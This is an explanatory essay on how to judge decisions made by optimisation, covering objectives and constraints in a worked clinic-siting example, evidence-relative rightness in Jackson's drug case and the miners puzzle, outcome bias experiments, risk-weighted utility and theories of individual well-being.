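# Defining a good decision when optimising for individuals, organisations or society

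## What optimisation does and where ethical judgement enters

Mathematical optimisation selects the best option from a set by a stated criterion. Delivery firms use it to plan routes, investors to divide money among assets, and health ministries to decide where to build. One branch, linear programming, became prominent during the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union looked for ways to plan on a large scale with limited budgets. Optimisation finds the best option by a given criterion but does not determine whether that criterion is a good one. That question belongs to ethics, welfare economics (which studies how economic arrangements affect people's well-being) and decision theory (which studies how to choose, especially when the outcome is uncertain).

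Every optimisation has the same few parts. The decision variable stands for whatever the decision-maker can choose: a location, a price, a share of a budget. The objective is the quantity that the optimisation tries to make as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable option must meet, whatever it costs in terms of the objective, and the options that meet all the constraints form the feasible set. The optimum is the feasible option with the best value of the objective. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, give the standard form:

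maximise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0

Here x is the decision, f is the objective, and each g and h is a constraint. An "optimal" decision is therefore the best by f among the options that the constraints allow, which does not necessarily make it a good one.

### One clinic, three sites

Suppose a health service can afford one new clinic, at any of three sites. Its planners forecast how many visits each site would get in a year, and how many of those would come from people with no other clinic within reach. The figures are invented.

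| Site | Total visits | Visits by people with no other clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Market town | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Road junction | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Upland valley | 4,000 | 3,800 |

The clinic goes to the market town if the objective is total visits, and to the valley if the objective is visits by people who have no other clinic. The planners could also keep total visits as the objective and add a constraint that at least 2,500 visits come from people with no other clinic. That rules out the town, so the clinic goes to the junction.

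The planners could instead combine the two aims by counting each visit from a person with no other clinic as worth w ordinary visits. The town then scores 8,000 + 1,000w, the junction 3,000 + 3,000w and the valley 200 + 3,800w. The town is best while w is below 2.5, the junction between 2.5 and 3.5, and the valley above 3.5. A computer can find the best site for any w, but the planners can't work out which w to use from the table.

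*Optimization-based strategic planning for geographical healthcare accessibility in developing countries* (Davila-Pena, Scaparra and den Hertog, 2026) reviews 56 studies, whose objectives include population coverage, travel distance, cost and equity. One common model selects sites to minimise the average distance people travel, but some residents can still be unacceptably far from any service when the average is low (*A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location*, 2024).

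The clinic example has a real counterpart in Ethiopia. For *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia*, Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) worked with the country's Ministry of Health and Public Health Institute on a tool for choosing where to build new health posts. They aimed to maximise the number of people within two hours' walk of a post. They also compared each district's share of the new posts with a target share, and recorded the result for the worst-served district. When they maximised coverage alone, at least one district with a target received no posts in each of the three regions of their main test. They then imposed district targets that favoured places with many unassisted home births or little postnatal care. The worst-off districts did better and total coverage fell only slightly, with a smaller loss at larger budgets. The same kind of correction causes a much larger loss in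 the invented example, where moving the clinic from the town to the junction gives up a third of all visits.

### The central argument

The worry about optimisation comes down to a short argument:

1. An optimiser ranks the permitted options only by its objective.
2. An objective can leave out something that matters, or give it the wrong weight.
3. So an option can score better on the objective and still be a worse decision. Better optimisation need not mean a better decision.

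The first premise is close to a definition, though constraints complicate it, because people often use them to protect a value that the objective lacks. Laufer and colleagues explain that this protection is limited, because a constraint sorts options into permitted and forbidden but gives no reason to prefer one permitted option to another. A developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats, and who otherwise maximises profit, will tend to build the minimum number. Some methods handle several objectives without combining them. They return a list of options, none of which beats another on every objective, and all three clinic sites would be on it. Somebody then has to choose from the list on grounds that come from outside the calculation.

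The second premise claims only that objectives can fall short. For example, a shirt-maker that minimises the cost of its textiles may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions, because its model doesn't include working conditions. More readers will resist this premise than the first, on the grounds that anything that matters could be added to the objective. Formally, any decision is optimal given the right objective and a small enough feasible set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, some philosophers similarly hold that any plausible moral theory could be written as a theory about consequences, though others dispute this. A complete objective may therefore exist in principle, but it would be little use to the health service, which would need to know which decisions are right before it could write the objective down.

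Better optimisation can lead to a worse decision. Suppose that 3 is the right value of w, so that the junction is the best site. Planners using a crude method to maximise total visits might happen to choose the junction. With better software, they would choose the town, which would increase total visits by half but be a worse decision. Better optimisation does improve decisions when the objective tracks what matters across the available options, and this argument does not show how often that condition fails.

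### Where the value judgements sit

Laufer and colleagues follow an optimisation from the first model to the final use and find value judgements throughout, starting with the list of options. Someone decides which choices are open, and to whom. A model may reduce a regulatory fine to a single dollar figure, which leaves out the bureaucratic and deliberative processes that produce real fines and the question of who ought to set them. In the clinic example, the only options are three sites, which excludes a mobile clinic or a bus to the nearest existing one.

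Choosing an objective means deciding which goals count, how much, and whose. Choosing whether to treat a value as an objective or a constraint also requires ethical judgement, though this is less obvious. For example, a city can hire private transport firms that maximise profit but must provide some minimum of access to poor neighbourhoods, or it can run a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Access and cost matter in both arrangements, but the service those neighbourhoods get may be very different. An important value does not always belong in the objective, since a car designed only for safety would never be driven.

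Measurement also involves choices. If the planners forecast visits from past attendance, they will expect few from a valley that has never had a clinic. Optimisation can also make measurement errors worse. Investors who tried an early method for choosing an optimal portfolio found that it did worse than human decisions, and even worse than splitting the money equally. The assets with the highest expected returns also had the largest estimation errors, so the method systematically put too much money into them.

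Finding an exact optimum often takes too much computation, so analysts solve an easier version of the problem or accept a nearly optimal answer. For siting health posts, repeatedly adding the site that gives the largest immediate gain guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage; with district targets, Choo and colleagues can guarantee only half. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual results may be far better. But any shortfall would leave people without a health post, so whether to accept that risk is mainly an ethical question. Laufer and colleagues ask that anyone who relies on an approximation at least state its guarantee.

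Their last concern is the use of "optimal" as a justification. Changing "maximise" to "minimise" makes the worst available option the optimal one, so calling an option optimal does not by itself justify choosing it. They support much of their case with illustrations, several of which they present as toy examples. These show that a value judgement can enter at each step. How often that judgement is bad is an empirical question, and they call for research on it.

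### What is good, what is right, and who may decide

We need a few terms to describe what an objective leaves out. Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. Utility is a number that represents how an option ranks for someone. Ordinal utility gives only the order, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 mean the same as 100, 2 and 1. With cardinal utility, the sizes of the gaps also matter. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, that person chooses as if maximising the expected value of a cardinal utility (its average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). Whether these utilities also measure well-being is disputed, and they do not by themselves show that one person's gain is larger than another's. We can learn what Jones prefers by asking what he would choose, but we cannot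 learn from this whether he cares more than Smith does.

A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no such change is possible. Moving the planned clinic from the town to the valley is not a Pareto improvement, because it would leave the townspeople worse off, and nor is moving it back, because the valley's residents would then lose out.

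Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. In utilitarianism, its best-known form, the right option is the one with the greatest total well-being. The classic version combines many separate claims (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eleven), including that pleasure is the only good and that equal benefits count equally whoever receives them. One can accept some of these claims and reject others.

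Utilitarianism seeks the greatest total benefit, so it can favour a small group when that group gains more than a larger one loses. A utilitarian who believes that a first clinic does far more good per visit than a second one could choose a valley with no clinic over a more populous area that already has one. *Enhancing Accessibility of Rural Populations through Vehicle-based Services* (2024) presents the utilitarian approach more narrowly, as putting a service closest to the most people, and contrasts it with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours those who are least well off.

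According to the most familiar forms of duty-based ethics, or deontology, some choices are wrong however good their results (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*, 2007). Suppose the health service had promised its clinic to the town. A classic utilitarian would consider only the effects of breaking the promise, while a deontologist may hold that the promise itself is binding, which would probably make it a constraint in an optimisation. Virtue ethics starts from character. When someone plainly needs help, a utilitarian will cite the gain in well-being, a deontologist a moral rule, and a virtue ethicist the fact that helping would be charitable or benevolent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Virtue Ethics*, 2003).

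The promise also shows that which outcome is best, which act is right and who is entitled to decide are separate questions. A clinic in the valley might be the best outcome, but building in the town might be the right act, given the promise. The choice might also belong to an elected district council, whatever the planning office thinks of either site. An objective can represent a judgement about which outcome is best, and a constraint can represent one about which act is right, but the standard form has no term for who is entitled to choose f.

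### The case against a single number

In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, Kloumann and Tygert (2020) argue that no algorithm which deals with people in any sophisticated way should optimise just one scalar, or single number. They point out that people differ in their values and in their ideas of fairness. Some want equal treatment and others want equal outcomes, and the two conflict. Constraints often matter more than whatever is optimised within them, much as the state of medicine and its regulation shape a doctor's practice more than the doctor's own decisions do. Pareto optimality does not solve the problem, because there are many Pareto optima and choosing among them means deciding what is fair.

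They add that individuals do not maximise a number either, and their main evidence is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Almost everyone prefers $1 billion for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 billion, a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Almost everyone also prefers a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion to an 11 per cent chance of $1 billion. If v₀, v₁ and v₂ are the values of nothing, $1 billion and $2 billion, the first choice implies that 0.11v₁ is greater than 0.10v₂ + 0.01v₀. The second implies that it is smaller, so no set of values fits both choices.

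These points differ in strength. Allais's puzzle is good evidence against predicting people's behaviour from a utility function. It is weaker evidence about how a health service should choose, since people who choose inconsistently may be making a mistake, and Kloumann and Tygert describe their memo as almost entirely descriptive. The point about Pareto optima shows that efficiency alone cannot determine the site, though a further principle might. Disagreement over values is the harder problem, because whatever w the planners choose, some residents will reject it.

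As an alternative, Kloumann and Tygert suggest something like the legal system, which sets boundaries and resolves conflicts case by case. They also cite doctors, who try to keep many test results within normal ranges rather than maximise a single health score. They concede that a sufficiently simple problem, such as steering a robotic vacuum cleaner, may need only one number. But boundaries may not settle where to put the clinic. The junction and the valley both meet a boundary of 2,500 visits from people with no other clinic, and whoever chooses between them ranks one above the other, even without a formula.

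### The reply on behalf of optimisation

Defenders of optimisation can reply that unaided judgement also contains values, which may never have been written down. Choo and colleagues observe that regional plans for health posts may rest on local knowledge, rules of thumb or political considerations. When they re-ran past decisions in the three Ethiopian regions, their simple algorithm covered more people than the experts' selections had. In 25 districts, a plan that kept some of the experts' sites and let the algorithm choose the rest covered more people than either, so the experts had evidently seen something that the algorithm missed. However, the test scored every plan on coverage, which was the algorithm's objective but may not have been the experts' only one. Choo and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, not a policy recommendation.

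A written objective also gives critics something to inspect. Laufer and colleagues cite a study by Ziad Obermeyer and others of an algorithm that helps to distribute health services to 200 million Americans a year. Its developers had trained it to predict patients' future costs rather than their needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so the algorithm recommended extra resources for too few of them. Obermeyer's team could trace the bias to its source because they could see the objective function. They also remarked that such access was unusual, which considerably weakens this argument for written objectives, because critics cannot inspect an objective that a company keeps private. Even a published model does not show whether its designers left something out carelessly or on purpose.

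There is less evidence that explicit objectives improve real decisions than the volume of research might suggest. Davila-Pena and colleagues regard optimisation as especially suitable where ad hoc planning is the norm, because it makes planners examine trade-offs systematically. Yet only four of the 56 studies they reviewed report that anyone put the results into practice. The case for writing the objective down is strongest where it helps decide who gets treatment, as with the United Kingdom's scoring formula for offering donor livers. If the health service publishes a weight of 2 for visits by people with no other clinic, the valley's residents can see why the town got the building and argue for a weight of 4 instead.

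## Judging a decision by what could be known when it was made

The clinic's planners compared their three sites as if the forecasts were certain, but the site that looked best in the forecasts may attract few patients once it opens. Anyone reviewing the choice later will know things the planners did not, and will have to decide whether to take that knowledge into account when judging them.

Three judgements about a decision and its outcome are easy to confuse. Suppose a doctor has chosen a treatment. The outcome is good if the patient does well. The decision was reasonable on the evidence if it made sense given what the doctor could have known at the time. It was right given all the facts if no other available treatment would have done better, whether or not anyone knew that. A patient may recover after a reckless choice, so an unreasonable decision can have a good outcome. If every available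 treatment is poor, even the choice that is right given all the facts can have a bad outcome.

A decision can also be a rational way of pursuing a bad end. A poisoner who carefully works out which drug is lethal has chosen well by his own aims. Expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice, sets out what people must do to pursue their ends consistently (Briggs 2015, reviewing *Risk and Rationality*). It does not assess the ends, so the poisoner can meet all its requirements.

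### Jackson's drug case

The philosopher Frank Jackson described the best-known case of this kind in 1991. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a skin condition and three drugs to choose from. Drug B is certain to relieve the condition but won't cure it completely. One of drugs A and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell from her evidence which is which. Suppose relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000.

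| Choice | If A is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| Drug B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

Jill knows that either A or C would do better than B for this patient, but she should still give B, because choosing A or C means an even chance of gaining 20 points or losing 1,080. A becomes the better bet only if she is more than 98 per cent sure that it is the cure. *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (Feldman, 2006) uses milder values of 75 for B, 100 for a cure and −100 for death, but B still has the higher expected value, at 75 compared with 0 for A or C.

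The answer depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value as well as on their order. If the wrong drug relieved the condition only a little less than B does, with a value of 70, the order of the three outcomes would stay the same, but A would have an expected value of 85 and Jill should take the gamble.

### Facts, evidence and belief

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a similar case, which they trace to Donald Regan and Derek Parfit. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If the rescuers block the right shaft, all ten live; if they block the wrong one, all ten drown; and if they block neither, one drowns. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five miners on average, while leaving both open saves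 nine for certain, so it seems obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither.

But it also seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts the obvious answer.

On the objective view, what people ought to do depends on all the facts, known or unknown, so the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft holds the miners. They cannot use this advice because they don't know which shaft that is. The philosopher G. E. Moore defended the objective view by arguing that we may justifiably say we ought to do something if it is probably the best option. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that the rescuers know for certain that leaving both shafts open is not the best option. They add that a driver who is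 almost sure that no car is coming still should not speed through a blind intersection.

On the subjective view, what people ought to do depends on what they believe. This makes carelessness too easy to justify, because if Jill believed on a hunch that A was the cure, she ought to give it. Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* rejects both the subjective and objective views and argues that we ought to do what is best in light of our evidence. He develops the argument in *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, where he says that a conscientious person never does what she believes she ought not to do. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give B, but if the objective view were true, she would know that giving B was wrong. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* suggests objectivists could reply that a conscientious person may knowingly commit a small wrong to avoid the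 risk of a much worse one. The reviewer admits that it would be odd for Jill to think "I know this is wrong" as she gave the safe drug.

Advice is a harder problem for evidence-based views. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to disagree with them, even though they had drawn the right conclusion from their own information. Many philosophers say that "ought" has an objective and a subjective sense, but then the adviser and the rescuers are using different senses and don't actually disagree. Kolodny and MacFarlane also imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will flow, and can see that blocking A would guarantee nine survivors. That adviser's "ought" matches neither all the facts nor the rescuers' evidence, so it would need a third sense. Kolodny and MacFarlane instead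 deny that we can always infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2026) also takes up the ideas that "ought" is relative to information and that this rule of inference fails with it.

Zimmerman counts as evidence only the justified beliefs that a person has actually formed. On this view, his reviewer points out, prisoners' right not to be a Nazi doctor's experimental subjects uncomfortably depends on whether the doctor appreciates the values behind that right. If all the evidence available to the doctor counted, and it showed that suffering matters, the prisoners would keep this right even if he sincerely believed that their suffering counted for nothing. The reviewer also observes that conscientious people look for more information to find out what they ought to do, which would be strange if their obligations depended only on the beliefs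 they already had.

The best standard for judging a past decision is probably what the person knew or could have found out with reasonable effort. By this standard, Jill has an excuse for not knowing which drug is lethal, but not for failing to read a label that identified it. An adviser, by contrast, should use everything he knows. People can accept both rules without agreeing on what "ought" means.

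### Outcome bias

Suppose Jill guesses, gives A and cures her patient. Many people will think better of her decision than it deserves. Antoine Arnauld complained about this habit in 1662, and psychologists call it outcome bias. Baron and Hershey tested for it in five experiments (*Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, 1988). They told participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, and varied the outcome.

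In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One decision concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students' average rating of the physician's decision to operate was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but they still showed the bias.

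A second experiment, with 41 people, had similar results. Baron and Hershey suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating, but they found this effect for only some of the decisions, so it can explain only part of the bias. They then tested gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where no information could be hidden. Forty people rated, on a scale from −30 to 30, a man's choice of an 80 per cent chance of $300 over a certain $200. They gave it 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

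In the fourth experiment, the physicians made the decision and other staff carried out the procedure, so a death could not reflect on the physicians' surgical skill. Participants still predicted that the physicians would be less competent in future after a bad outcome, by about 3 points out of 100.

The last experiment involved 111 students, each of whom saw only one outcome. In one version, another student bet on drawing a red card from a mystery deck, whose mix of red and black cards was unknown, and then switched to an ordinary deck for the second bet. Switching made sense after a loss, because a black card suggested that the mystery deck held fewer red ones, but it made less sense after a win. Yet when the other student won both bets, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. When the student lost both, three became more willing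 and 12 became less willing.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case online with 692 people, who each read one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap is larger than in 1988, but the studies' different designs make the sizes hard to compare. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists no other replication of the 1988 paper, and this one covers only one of the original scenarios.

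Aiyer and colleagues also found that only 44 of 705 respondents said outcomes should not count. Those 44 rated successes higher anyway, which is a mistake by their own standard. Most of the others thought outcomes were relevant, and we can call them biased only if we assume that the quality of a decision depends on what the decision-maker could know. Baron and Hershey defend that assumption by arguing that nobody can use an outcome that has not happened yet to improve a decision.

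They accept that outcomes can be evidence about a decision. If we know nothing about what the decision-makers knew, a space-shuttle accident is a fair reason to suspect they chose badly. We can also learn from outcomes over many similar cases. We learn little about Jill's judgement from one cured patient, but if a hospital's doctors guessed between A and C for a thousand such patients, about 500 would die.

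### Moral luck

Suppose two doctors in Jill's position both guess, and one patient recovers while the other dies. The doctors had the same evidence and took the same risk, so by an evidence-based standard they decided equally badly. Most of us would still blame the doctor whose patient died more, and she would probably blame herself more. We seem to judge people partly by things outside their control, even though we think we shouldn't. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s as "moral luck".

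Baron and Hershey suggest that it can make sense to punish people more when they cause more harm. It is usually hard to establish what someone knew, so severe harm is a clue to negligence, and a general rule may also set clearer precedents. This is a good defence of what courts do, but it does not explain our reaction to the two doctors, because we know exactly what each of them knew.

It is more plausible that the two doctors made equally bad decisions but have different responsibilities afterwards than that they are equally to blame and the difference in our reactions is just more outcome bias. The second view is consistent, but it seems to overlook that the doctor whose patient died has to face a bereaved family and may owe them an apology and compensation. An evidence-based standard can therefore be correct for decisions without covering everything for which we hold people responsible.

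How people assign responsibility is less predictable than this example suggests. Aiyer and colleagues found that participants held decision-makers slightly more responsible for successes than for failures (6.01 versus 5.51 on a seven-point scale).

Judging decisions by the evidence available reduces the role of luck but cannot remove it, because luck also affects the evidence. If a laboratory mislabels a sample, a careful doctor may make a reasonable decision that does serious harm. Luck also affects which cases a doctor sees, so a careless doctor may never meet one where carelessness matters.

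### Expected value and aversion to risk

Judging decisions on the evidence requires some way to combine the possible outcomes with their probabilities. The usual standard is to maximise expected value:

EV(a) = Σ P(Oᵢ | a) × V(Oᵢ)

Here P is the probability of outcome Oᵢ if someone chooses option a, and V is that outcome's value. By this standard, raising the chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent is worth as much as raising it from 80 to 90. But Lewis and Simmons (2019) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances when those chances are already high, and suggest that a forward-looking form of outcome bias is the reason.

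A more serious objection is that expected value ignores how widely the possible results are spread. A coin toss between 170 and 0 has an expected value of 85, so it ranks above a guaranteed 80, although many sensible people would take the 80. Expected value can allow for ordinary caution about money by giving a second million less value than the first, since it usually improves a life less. But the philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that people may reasonably avoid risk even after this adjustment.

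In her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble is worth its worst outcome plus each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, r(p) might be p². The coin toss is then worth 0 + 0.25 × 170 = 42.5, well below 80. This function also fits the common choices in Allais's puzzle, which no set of ordinary expected utilities can do. Let $1 billion be worth 1 and $2 billion be worth 2:

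- The certain $1 billion is worth 1, and the gamble against it is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901.
- The 10 per cent chance of $2 billion is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, and the 11 per cent chance of $1 billion is worth 0.11² = 0.0121.

Defenders of expected utility have several replies. As Buchak reports in a response to her critics, Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can represent the preferences of her cautious people after all. One way is to count the risk someone took as part of the outcome. Briggs argues that these people lose a valuable way to simplify their decisions. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, maintain that Buchak's theory applies only when each outcome is described completely, including any uncertainty that remains after the prize. They argue that the theory is then difficult to reconcile with the common choices in Allais's puzzle. Buchak thinks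 her original claims survive, but she grants that her theory has some drawbacks.

According to Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak agrees that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preference and denies only that it is necessary. On her view, a health service that ranks its options by expected value is therefore not irrational, though it may be taking risks that its patients could reasonably refuse. Expected value is easiest to defend for thousands of small, independent decisions, where good and bad luck tend to cancel out, and harder to defend for a single decision that could bankrupt the service. Jackson's case does not depend on the dispute over expected utility, since applying the risk function r(p) = p² lowers the value of drug A from −450 to −725.

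### Standards of rightness and methods of deciding

A standard of rightness specifies what makes a decision right, while a method of deciding is a procedure people can follow. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one with the best actual results and still advise people to choose by expected value, because they cannot know the results in advance. Feldman attributes this position to the philosopher Mark Timmons and argues that the method is even less practical than the standard. Jill would first have to list her options. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, and Jill could also vary the doses or combine drugs. She would then need every possible outcome of each option, with its value and probability. Even to limit herself to the most important outcomes, she would have to know which those were.

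This is a strong objection to calculating everything, but a weaker one to making rough estimates. A doctor who compares four treatments and two or three outcomes of each may still choose better than one who makes no comparison. Whether she does is an empirical question. If doctors get better results by following a simple protocol than by estimating probabilities, a theory based on results implies that they should follow the protocol.

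In *Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, Smith interprets a well-known objection to consequentialism as the claim that even successful calculation might make things worse if everyone did it. If enough people acted to maximise value impartially, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would probably be worse off. A consequentialist can reply that people should then aim at something else. This keeps impartial value as the standard for judging decisions, but the standard may be a poor guide to everyday choices.

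### Writing an objective under uncertainty

Whoever writes an objective has to decide how it will treat uncertainty. Using only the most likely scenario can be dangerous. If Jill thought that A was 60 per cent likely to be the cure, that scenario would give A a score of 100 and B a score of 80, so an optimiser would choose A even though its expected value would be −340. Using expected value avoids this mistake, but the writer must still decide whether it is cautious enough. One alternative is a constraint that rules out any treatment with more than a certain risk of death.

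The list of options should include finding out more, because an optimiser that can choose only among drugs will never recommend a test. A test that identified the cure would raise Jill's expected result from 80 to 100, so it is worth doing if its drawbacks amount to less than 20 points.

The author should also decide in advance how reviewers will judge the results. If a hospital scores each doctor on the outcome of a single case, a lucky guess earns 100 and the sensible choice earns 80, so the hospital rewards recklessness. The health service can avoid this by saving its forecasts and the evidence behind them when it opens the clinic. If few patients come, reviewers can then check whether the planners overlooked something they could have known.

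## What is good for one person

In Jackson's drug case, a complete cure was worth 100 points and partial relief 80. It hardly mattered what the points measured, because almost everyone agrees that a complete cure is better for the patient than partial relief, and that either is better than death. People agree much less about whether an evening on a social network or a long talk with a flattering chatbot was good for someone, so we need an account of well-being to judge those cases.

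Well-being includes only what is good for a person in itself. Wealth is valuable as a means to other things (Happier Lives Institute, *The philosophy of wellbeing*, 2025), so it can raise someone's well-being without being part of it. What is good for someone may also differ from what is morally good. For example, an admirable gift to charity may do nothing for the donor. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of well-being into three groups, according to whether they base it on pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of objective goods.

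### Pleasure, desire and a list of goods

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best argument for it is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit people who never enjoy it. Robert Nozick challenged it in 1974 by imagining an "experience machine" that would give you whatever experiences you valued most, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of your life. You would not know you were on it. If only pleasure mattered, you should plug in. Nozick thought that would be a big mistake, because we want to do things as well as experience doing them.

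Hedonists can reply that people who chase pleasure directly get less of it than people who become absorbed in a book or a game. If so, believing that real activities matter in themselves would make us happier, and we would recoil from the machine even if hedonism were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats this dispute as unresolved and criticises philosophers who dismiss hedonism after considering the machine only briefly. The reply weakens the objection, but it gives no independent reason to think that the deceived novelist has missed nothing.

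According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants, so people with different desires can have very different good lives. This explains what is wrong with the machine, since the novelist wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one. But a desire can come true without the person ever finding out. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. You want the stranger to recover, you never meet again, and much later the stranger does recover. It is hard to believe that this makes your own life go any better. A desire theorist could count only desires about one's own life, but would then have to decide whether a father's desire for his daughter abroad to be safe is about his life or hers.

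Some desires about one's own life seem not to count either. In another of Parfit's cases, a free and plentiful drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning. A lifetime on the drug would contain thousands of extra satisfied desires, yet you have no reason to start. Desire theorists can answer by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, including the desire not to become an addict.

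According to objective list theories, some things, commonly including friendship and knowledge, are good for people for reasons other than enjoyment or desire. The best argument for these theories is that desire theories seem to get the explanation backwards. We want to write a great novel because we think it would be a good thing to do, rather than thinking it good because we want to do it.

List theories have difficulty with people who do not care about the goods on the list. Suppose a recluse has tried friendship and found it tedious. A list theorist may have to claim that her life would go better with friends she does not want, which strikes many people as elitist. One response is that a theory can be elitist and true. Another is to adopt a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits people only if they enjoy it or want it. This avoids the claim about the recluse, but it seems to imply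 that a girl who has never learned to want an education loses nothing by going without one. To avoid that implication, the hybrid theory must count what she would want under better conditions.

All three theories support giving Jill's patient the safe drug, and they agree about most of what a health service does. They disagree when someone can change what people feel or want without changing much else in their lives, as the designer of an online feed often can.

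### Why economists and designers use preferences

Pleasure is hard to measure and even harder to compare between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists therefore came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which people's choices could reveal. They could then rank each person's preferences, represent the ranking with a utility function and use money as a standard of value.

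Online platforms have a similar reason to rely on choices. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that platforms have vast records of what users click and watch, but far fewer survey answers. Platforms therefore assume that what users do reveals what they want, which economists call revealed preference.

One can defend this practice without a desire theory. A hedonist may think that people usually know what they will enjoy, so their choices are good evidence of what is good for them. This defence is more plausible, and it allows that choices are sometimes bad evidence.

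### Where choices mislead

People may know little about the options they reject, so their choices can be poor evidence of what is best for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay in the monastery or work outside it as a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what those lives are like, so he stays.

People also lose control of themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest hopes someone will take the bowl away, but the host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill it. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have been glad of a refill.

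The third problem is that people adapt their preferences to what they can get. Jon Elster named his book on the subject *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Widows were badly deprived, and Sen argued that they had learned not to complain. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them to expect better, after which their discontent rose sharply. A planner who relied on satisfaction surveys would conclude that the programme had made them worse off.

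Because people may adjust their desires to poor circumstances, Sen and Nussbaum judge lives partly by capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, such as living in good health. This is close to an objective list, but people remain free not to use a capability. Adjusted desires can still be a sound guide to what is good for someone. An injured athlete who comes to love coaching has also adjusted her desires, and it would be insulting to discount her happiness. Elster distinguished deliberate changes of this kind from those that happen without the person noticing, but an observer often cannot tell which has occurred.

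### Informed preferences and who corrects them

The usual fix is to count what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. The monk's choice then counts for little until he knows what a gardener's life is like. But even fully informed people may have odd desires. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her if she really is informed and has no neurosis, while others see this as a reason to reject the theory.

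For anyone who writes an objective, the more pressing problem is that somebody has to specify how to correct a person's preferences. A smoker may already know the statistics on lung cancer. An adviser might want to count what the smoker would choose after a week on a cancer ward, and a tobacco company might want to count what he would choose if he fully appreciated the pleasure of smoking. Both can call the result his informed preference. Specifying the correction is even harder for self-control and adaptation, because the adviser must also decide how calm or how free of past deprivation the imagined person should be.

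Corrections are safest when the person can confirm them. The abbot could let the monk work in the garden for a month and then ask him again. Nobody can run that test on a preference the person would have had after a different childhood, so a planner who relies on one is largely relying on a theory of what is good for people.

### Three answers to inconsistent choices

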